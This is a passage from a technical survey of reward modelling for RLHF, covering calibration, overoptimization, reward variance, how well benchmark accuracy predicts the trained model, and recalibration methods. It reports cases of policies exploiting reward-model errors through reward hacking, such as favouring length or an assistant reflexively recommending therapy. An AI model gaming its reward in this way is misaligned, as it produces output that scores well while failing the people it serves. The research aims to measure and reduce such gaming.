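| Judge | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
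| Gemma-2-9B, original | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 |

For Gemma, temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE without changing any verdicts, so over a third of the original calibration error was an error of scale. Reinforcement learning gave a much better Brier score because it also improved the verdicts. A comparison by ECE alone would have ranked temperature scaling first, which takes less compute, and missed that improvement.

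Li and colleagues took most of the labels in this experiment from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played randomly chosen personas, because few datasets have enough human labels per pair. The results show that a judge can learn a distribution of preferences from single labels, but not that this distribution matches how real readers divide, since labels from one model playing many people may vary in different ways than labels from real people. On a separate dataset with human labels, the trained Gemma judge agreed with people 73% of the time, more than GPT-4 did, but this again measures the judge's verdicts, not how well it predicts the split among readers.

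### When the policy moves away from the data

Bai and colleagues tested what happens to the reward during training by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They then trained policies to score well on the first reward model and used the second only to check the results. The two models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave the policy higher average scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

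The gap shows that the policy was exploiting errors specific to one reward model. If the first model scores a typical response 3.0 above one from the starting policy and the second scores it only 2.0 above, the predicted win rates are 95% and 88%. The policy is better by both measures, so this would be an error in scale but not necessarily in ranking. The test can't detect mistakes that both models share, which are likely because the same crowdworkers labeled both halves. When crowdworkers judged policies directly at several points in training, their judgments didn't match the win rates that the scores predicted.

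In one example of such errors, an earlier version of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, where examples were scarce, while its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. Asking crowdworkers to pick the more harmful reply made this worse, because the data then contained little information about how to reply excellently to a harmful request.

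### Overoptimization

Measuring how true quality changes over a whole training run would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized against these smaller models with best-of-n or PPO and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

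The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt and raises the gold score by 1.0. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

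Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimize harder against them before quality fell. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing, and four passes over the same data did no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't produce a better policy at any given KL divergence from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

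Overoptimization in this experiment came from ranking errors among the highest-scoring responses, not from a wrong overall scale. The gold model's labels recorded only which response scored higher, even in near-ties, so the smaller models' probabilities were miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected each model's scale afterwards by multiplying its scores by a constant. Rescaling does not change which response best-of-n picks, so the gold score would have fallen just as much if the scale had been right from the start.

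Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline either. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The expected true quality of a response is then

average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This is a scale error, which halving the scores would correct, and true quality still rises whenever the score does. For true quality to fall, something else has to go wrong. Gao and colleagues think it is mainly that the policy leaves the region the data covers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

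### What later work changed

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods like DPO, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fit the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the exact form of the curve may not mean much. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

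Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The square root comes from treating response quality as a draw from a normal distribution. The best of n draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and picking it results in a KL divergence of about log n. Labels limit the gain in a similar way, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses.

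The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling M raises the budget by only about 0.7, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the square root. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples, so nobody has yet tested the rule on a policy trained with reinforcement learning or on human labels.

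The proof also shows how calibration could help with overoptimization. It uses an ideal reward model that scores each response at its expected true quality given the labels. If the labels provide no information about a response, it gets an average score. The policy's expected score then equals its expected true quality, so raising one can't lower the other, and extra optimization eventually stops helping but does no harm. This requirement is much stricter than calibration on a test set, because the scores have to be right on average for whichever responses the policy ends up writing.

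### Keeping the reward model accurate

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's own responses and refit the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds with a fresh reward model each time, the final gold score rises by

b × d × log k

This assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. The extra term depends on b and does not change a, so refitting reduces errors caused by moving away from the training data but not errors caused by ordinary noise.

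New labels are expensive, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to do without them. They point out that a reward model can't fit everything perfectly, and fits best where its data is densest. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses, the best fit to those responses generally isn't the best fit to what the policy writes later. Their method refits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

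weight = [π(A | x) × π(B | x)] / [π_start(A | x) × π_start(B | x)]

If the policy has become twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times as much. For full-length responses, these ratios can be so large that a few pairs would dominate the fit. The researchers therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 and make another adjustment. The power alone reduces a weight of e^100 to about 1.1, so the correction they apply is mild. In each new round, they also move the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy.

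With an 8-billion-parameter reward model as labeler and judge, a 1-billion-parameter summarizer trained with the method beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three runs. For a chatbot based on Qwen 2.5, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, the summarizer's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the new reference point rather than the corrected reward model. In a separate set of single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the new reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. With two rounds, refitting the reward model added only about one point, less than the usual variation between runs. Ackermann and colleagues also found that weakening PPO's KL penalty alone helped, but less than their method did.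 Win rates can't show whether the refitted reward models ranked the policy's responses better or gave more accurate score differences.

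## Which properties of a reward model predict the quality of the trained model

A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Benchmarks mostly report accuracy because measuring it takes only labeled pairs, not a full training run. Several groups have tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model by training many policies that differed mainly in their reward models and comparing the results.

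### Human votes on nine policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to compare language models trained with different reward models. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine public reward models. From each reward model's scores, they built a preference dataset in which the chosen response was the highest-scoring one and the rejected response came from a random place in the ranking. They then trained a copy of the language model on each dataset with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models.

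The table compares the policies' Arena ratings with three measures of the reward models, based on 16,038 human-labeled pairs of responses from 20 other language models. Rank correlation measures how closely the reward model's ranking of those 20 models matched the voters' ranking. The Brier score measures how confident the reward model was in its ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Brier score | Policy's Arena rating |
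|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1172 |

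Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rating of 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models failed to improve it. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest rating.

Accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.71 with the policies' ratings in these figures. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues replaced overall accuracy with accuracy on the kinds of prompts where each reward model was weak. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Rank correlation, which measures how well a reward model ranks whole language models, predicted almost nothing. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma-27B was the best at ranking the 20 language models but the least accurate on individual pairs, and its policy was among the worst.

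The Brier score also failed to predict the ratings, with a correlation of −0.06. This is only weak evidence about calibration, because this Brier score measures confidence about which language model is better overall, not about which of two responses people prefer. The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only nine policies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.6 for the Brier score, and from about 0.1 to 0.9 for accuracy.

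The experiment also couldn't have detected an effect of reward scale, because the DPO datasets recorded only which response scored higher. Frick and colleagues caution that they tested one base model and an offline method, and that other training methods may depend on different properties of a reward model.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, includes a test called Ties that measures the size of score differences as well as the ranking. Its 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have several equally good answers. The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. A reward model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5 meets the first condition but not the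 second. A policy trained with it would learn to prefer red to green more strongly than green to brown.

Malik and colleagues describe this as testing whether a reward model is well calibrated between equally valid answers. But the test compares score gaps only with each other, so doubling all the scores doesn't change the result. A reward model could therefore pass while being badly overconfident about what people prefer.

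Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-n by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained only on demonstrations. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose, measured on seven sets of tasks. The Ties scores had a lower correlation, but few tasks in those seven sets have several equally good answers.

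The benchmark was less useful for predicting the results of PPO. The same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, was trained with each of 17 reward models. Weak reward models led to worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with similar data.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this because they had started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and not from a Tulu model. Both were built from the same pretrained model with different post-training, but the mismatch still prevented much of the improvement. Results also got worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished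 reward model.

The results don't establish why the mismatch matters. The reward model may score the policy's responses less reliably, or its scores may be on the wrong scale for the KL penalty. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But this is a small change, and the scales of two reward models can differ by much more.

Other experiments also found that success in best-of-n doesn't guarantee success in reinforcement learning. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger one improved PPO, but by much less than it improved best-of-n. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-n, as scored by a larger reward model, but two of them soon made the policy worse when used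 with PPO. A plausible explanation is that PPO, unlike best-of-n, can move the policy toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

The length of training can change which reward model looks best. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter judge with a version trained for judging. When both judges reasoned before answering, the policy trained with the improved judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy trained with the improved judge stayed ahead throughout. In a separate comparison of several checkpoints of one judge, the most accurate checkpoint did not lead to the best policy.

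A benchmark may predict results better when it closely matches what developers want to improve. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, wrote pairs in which both responses are good but only one suits a particular user. The best reward model picked that response about 76% of the time. Scores on this benchmark predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO better than scores on an earlier personalized benchmark did. However, the same personal criteria were used to create the pairs and to grade the policies, which accounts for some of this correlation.

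### When more accuracy did not help

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models led to better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions at length, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by stopping each reward model's training at different points. On relevance, for example, accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

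This is weak evidence that accuracy can be harmful. The reward models used to evaluate the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models under test. The researchers also picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training length. If the measurements are noisy and most of the candidates have moderate accuracy, a moderately accurate one can easily come first by luck, even if accuracy helps on average.

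In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that better reward models generally led to better policies, but only up to a point, after which further gains in accuracy on the standard test data made the policies neither better nor worse. The researchers trained ten reward models and ten starting policies, all based on LLaMA2-7B, on different amounts of data and combined each reward model with each policy. GPT-4 graded the trained policies' answers to questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

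Lu and colleagues think this happens because a reward model's accuracy on the standard test data doesn't carry over to the policy's own responses. They compared their best reward model's choices with people's on pairs of responses from two of their policies. The model and the people disagreed on roughly 40% of the pairs (the abstract gives 35%), where guessing would give 50%. Removing the prompts that caused these disagreements improved the trained policy.

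Disagreement among people could explain much of this mismatch. In Bai et al., researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on about 37% of pairs, so a mismatch of 35% to 40% doesn't by itself show that a reward model is bad. The improvement after removing prompts is better evidence that the reward model's mistakes were limiting the policy's quality.

### Policy regret and a direct test of calibration

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much is lost by training on an imperfect reward model, which they call policy regret. They made ten reward models from the same data by flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each one in turn as the true standard, or "golden" model, and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 combinations. Their practical measure is

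[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

J is a policy's average score from the golden model, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the imperfect copy, and π* is a policy trained on the golden model with the same settings. For example, if π₀ scores 2.0, π* scores 4.0 and π scores 3.5, the result is 0.75, which means that training on the copy achieved three-quarters of the improvement from training on the golden model.

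Accuracy predicted this measure fairly well. On the original benchmark's pairs, the rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, although reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of excellent and average responses, while for best-of-n, pairs of average and poor responses were more informative. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward higher-quality responses.

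They also tested calibration directly. With five responses to each prompt, accuracy correlated with the result at 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. Expected calibration error (ECE) correlated at only 0.17 and 0.06.

However, calibration could have had little effect in this experiment. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses. The researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, so there was no penalty to weigh against differences in score. The golden model always prefers the response it scores higher, so its preferences didn't include the disagreement among readers that a calibrated reward model would predict. Finally, a useless reward model can have a low ECE, so ECE would predict quality poorly even if calibration helped among equally accurate reward models.

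In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues ran PPO with a KL penalty, but they compared the results only with the reward model's accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with β = 0.05 and 0.63 with β = 0.10. A moderate penalty may make results more predictable by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

### Reward variance

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this matters for the speed of training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. If y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy, it equals

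½ × average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

If the policy writes two summaries of the beach post equally often and the reward model scores them 1.4 and 0.4, the reward variance is 0.25. If the scores are 1.4 and 1.3, the variance is 0.0025. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the accuracy is too.

Low variance slows training because the policy learns from differences between scores. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate parameter for each response, and raising that parameter makes the response more likely. The average reward then changes with the parameter for response y at a rate of

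π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − average reward]

For the two summaries, the rates are 0.25 and −0.25 when the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, but only 0.025 and −0.025 when the scores are 1.4 and 1.3. The sum of the squared rates over all responses is never more than the reward variance, because no probability is above 1. So if the variance is tiny, the average reward barely changes in any direction. Researchers call such an objective flat. The KL penalty doesn't move the policy at the start of training either, because its slope is zero while the policy and the reference model are identical.

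The slope could in principle grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues' first theorem rules this out for language models that generate text token by token. If V is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

This applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

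The second theorem compares two reward models. Let t be the time until the average true reward has risen by γ. For any starting policy π₀, there is a reward model with an accuracy of 100% for which t is as long as one likes. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible responses, for which t is at most proportional to

1 / π₀(y_γ | x)

Here y_γ is a response whose true reward is more than γ above the policy's average at the start of training. The accurate reward model ranks all responses correctly but gives almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives a much higher score to one good response, so the policy quickly learns to write it.

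These are extreme cases, and Razin and colleagues stress that they don't imply accurate reward models are bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly. Another theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's typical responses but nearly equal rewards to another's. The second and third results assume a separate parameter for each response, and all three assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples.

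### Testing variance on Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning, with the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts paired with the policy's own responses from 0% to 100% and using other models' responses for the rest. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows each reward model's variance, measured after they put all the rewards on a common scale, and its accuracy on the policy's responses (on-policy) and on other models' responses (off-policy).

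| Reward model | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO for six passes through the prompts, with three runs per reward. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM itself, although improvement was measured with ArmoRM.

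After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward. On-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28, and off-policy accuracy −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With so few reward models, the compressed one, which the researchers built to be both perfectly accurate and slow, has a large influence on these results, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

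Variance mainly predicted early progress. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models usually also achieved a given improvement with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. The reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

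High variance alone doesn't make a reward model the best one for training. Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and led to the largest increases in the reward used for training. But because it was inaccurate, the models trained with it did not achieve the highest true rewards. The best reward model varied with the starting policy and wasn't always the most accurate one.

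Reward variance depends partly on the scale of the scores, since multiplying them all by c multiplies the variance by c². Razin and colleagues therefore put the rewards on a common scale. The remaining differences depend on whether a reward model separates the responses that the particular policy being trained tends to write. Developers can partly compensate for low variance with a higher learning rate, longer training, or GRPO with division by the standard deviation, but these remedies also amplify noise in the scores.

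### Errors that speed up training

Accuracy also counts every ranking error equally. A follow-up paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), argues that some errors do no harm and others help. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect. An error in the score of a poor response also has little effect as long as the score stays below the policy's average, because training still makes that response less likely.

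The helpful errors involve mediocre responses. Suppose that a policy produces an excellent response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 45% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.275. By the formula for the simplest policy, the push toward the excellent response is 0.05 × 0.725 = 0.036, and the push toward the mediocre one is 0.45 × 0.225 = 0.101. The push toward the mediocre response is initially almost three times as strong because the policy produces it more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck on such responses for an arbitrarily long time.

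If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of 0, the average falls to 0.05. The push toward the excellent response rises to 0.048, and the mediocre one now becomes less likely. This reward model is less accurate because it doesn't distinguish mediocre responses from bad ones, but the policy improves faster.

Shang and colleagues used this theory to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation could be weak. The theory assumes a simplified policy and a single prompt, so it leaves out how learning on one prompt affects the others.

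### Three reward models with the same ranking

A reward model's accuracy depends on the order of its scores, its variance on how far apart they are, and its calibration on whether those distances match people's preferences. Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C equally often. People prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. The table compares three reward models that all rank the responses correctly.

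| | Compressed | Calibrated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B and C | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 6, 3, 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.007 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Predicted preference for A over B | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| Initial push toward A | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Share of A at the optimum with β = 1 | 37% | 67% | 95% |
| Share of A with best-of-4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

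The stretched reward model has the highest variance and trains the policy fastest, but it greatly overstates how much people prefer A. The calibrated reward model has only moderate variance. If people were almost evenly split among the three responses, a calibrated reward model would have very low variance, and training would be slow because the policy could improve only a little by people's own standards.

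Changing β could correct a reward model's scores if they were compressed on every prompt or stretched on every prompt, but not if they were compressed on some prompts and stretched on others. Measuring accuracy or the average variance over all prompts can't reveal this kind of error.

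## Methods that recalibrate the reward, and the models they produce

Changing β can't correct errors that vary across prompts or kinds of response, so several groups have tried to correct the reward scores directly. They all call this calibration, but some methods change which response scores higher, while others change only the gaps between scores. When a method changes the ranking, any improvement in the trained model may come from a better ranking, so it isn't evidence that more accurate probabilities help.

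### Removing a preference for length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of a response's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + b(length of y)

They estimate the bonus b from the scores, without new labels or retraining. They score a large set of responses, plot each score against the response's length in characters, and fit a smooth curve with locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives the most weight to responses of similar length. The curve gives the average score at each length, and the corrected score is the original score minus this average. Fitting the curve to 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one CPU.

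Suppose a long answer scores 3.0 and a short one scores 2.5. If the average score is 2.8 for answers of the same length as the long one and 1.9 for answers of the same length as the short one, subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.2 and 0.6, so the short answer ranks higher.

This correction works only if average quality is the same at every length. If longer responses are better, for example because they cover more of a post's important information, the correction removes reward they should keep.

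Huang and colleagues tested how the correction affects trained models, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, each with two reward models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model scored five of the language model's own responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair for DPO. Using the corrected scores instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 points for Gemma. DPO also lowered the models' average on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and the correction reduced this loss.

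A much simpler method, subtracting 0.001 points per character, also worked well. But reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be negligible for one and excessive for another. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models, the fixed penalty did nothing for one reward model and made another's ranking worse. The regression avoids this problem because it estimates the bonus in the reward model's own units.

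The gains in win rate are large, but they are based on GPT-4's judgments of responses at equal length and don't show that people would prefer the responses. Because DPO used only the order of the scores, the improvement must have come from the pairs where the correction changed which response scored highest or lowest.

### Correcting favoritism toward certain models

Reward models can also overrate the output of particular language models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) compared the average scores that five reward models gave to many language models with the language models' Arena ratings. Scores mostly rose with ratings, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes scored above models that voters rated much higher. The overrated models had all undergone preference training, so they may have learned patterns that reward models in general score too highly.

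To correct this, Zhu and colleagues had the overrated Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini each respond to 20,000 prompts, and a reward model scored the responses. The two models' Arena ratings imply how often people would prefer Gemma's response. The researchers then looked for a single number Δ that, when added to all of Gemma's scores, makes the reward model's average prediction match:

average of σ(Gemma's score + Δ − GPT-4o-mini's score) = win rate implied by Arena

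For example, if Gemma's response always scored 1.0 higher than GPT-4o-mini's, the reward model would predict a 73% win rate for Gemma. If Gemma's Arena rating were 100 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's, the implied win rate would be 36%, and Δ would be −1.58. The researchers use the adjusted scores to relabel the winner of each pair, then train the reward model on the new labels for one pass.

CHARM is closer than the length correction to calibration against people's choices, because it compares predicted probabilities with human votes. But it matches only one average, and the errors behind that average vary by type of prompt. On a measure where 0 is perfect agreement with Arena, Skywork's reward model had a mismatch of 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning, 0.54 for creative writing and 0.89 for factual questions. Fitting a separate Δ for each type of prompt raised the reward model's average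 accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 71.4% to 72.3%. The new labels record only which adjusted score is higher, so the retrained reward model could still be overconfident even if Δ is exactly right.

Adjusting with a single Δ raised Skywork's accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 71.5%. Retraining Skywork on the same responses without the adjustment gave 70.0%, so the gain came from the adjustment, not the extra training. The reward model with the least favoritism at the start did not improve.

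There is much less evidence on trained models. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs labeled by either the original Skywork reward model or the corrected one. They tested the results on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Under strict scoring, the model followed all the instructions in 56.8% of prompts before DPO, 56.2% after training with the original reward model and 57.7% after training with the corrected one. Under looser scoring, the figures were 62.1%, 62.3% and 64.9%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so training with the corrected reward model gained 8 prompts over training with the original under strict scoring and 14 under looser scoring, which could easily be chance. IFEval also doesn't measure whether readers like the writing.

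The correction may also have gone too far on style, turning a bias toward emoji into a bias against them. In the original pairs, emoji appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones. After the adjustment, they appeared 0.6 times as often. For bold text, the ratio fell from about 1.25 to 0.87.

### Replacing scores with ranks

InfAlign comes closer to rescaling the scores without changing their ranking. Before training, Balashankar and colleagues sample 100 responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them. During PPO, the reward for a new response is the share of those 100 that it outscores. They prove a bound on the sampling error. With 100 responses, there is a 95% chance that the estimated share is within 0.14 of the true share for every possible response to the prompt.

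Converting scores to ranks never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, but it can create ties. A response that scores higher than all 100 samples gets a reward of 1, regardless of the margin. This limit may protect against overoptimization, because raising the reward model's score further doesn't increase the reward.

Balashankar and colleagues trained Google's PaLM-2 S on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model that agreed with human labels on 76% to 78% of pairs. They compared InfAlign with PPO on the ordinary scores, with IPO, and with two methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, InfAlign had a higher win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness. On summaries, it only matched the best of the other methods. It also did about as well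 as GRPO, which is unsurprising because GRPO also puts the scores for each prompt on a common scale.

The gains on dialogue suggest that the scale of the reward matters even when the ranking stays almost the same. But they don't show that a calibrated scale is best, since ranks discard how strongly people prefer one response to another. The measure of success also favored ranks, which in theory are the best reward for maximizing win rate under a KL penalty. A test that also measured how much better each response was might have given a different result.

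The best reward scale can depend on how people will use the model. If a program will generate four responses and show only the best one (best-of-4), training should favor occasional excellent responses. Balashankar and colleagues therefore replace the rank u with e^(10u). Moving from a rank of 0.5 to 0.6 then adds 255 to the reward, while moving from 0.9 to 1.0 adds about 13,900. The new reward is not a probability, but it raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, compared with the best existing method.

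The researchers also say that their calibration reduces reward hacking, but they tested this on reward models, not policies. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. The calibrated reward model was more accurate than the uncalibrated one. But their own proof shows that converting scores to ranks can't reverse which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so the improvement must have come from ties or from some other difference between the two reward models.

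### Putting score gaps back into DPO

DPO and similar methods train only on which response won. If three summaries score 2.0, 0.6 and 0.5, DPO treats all three pairs as equally clear, although the last two summaries are almost tied. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes value-based calibration, which tries to make the policy's probabilities reflect the gaps between scores.

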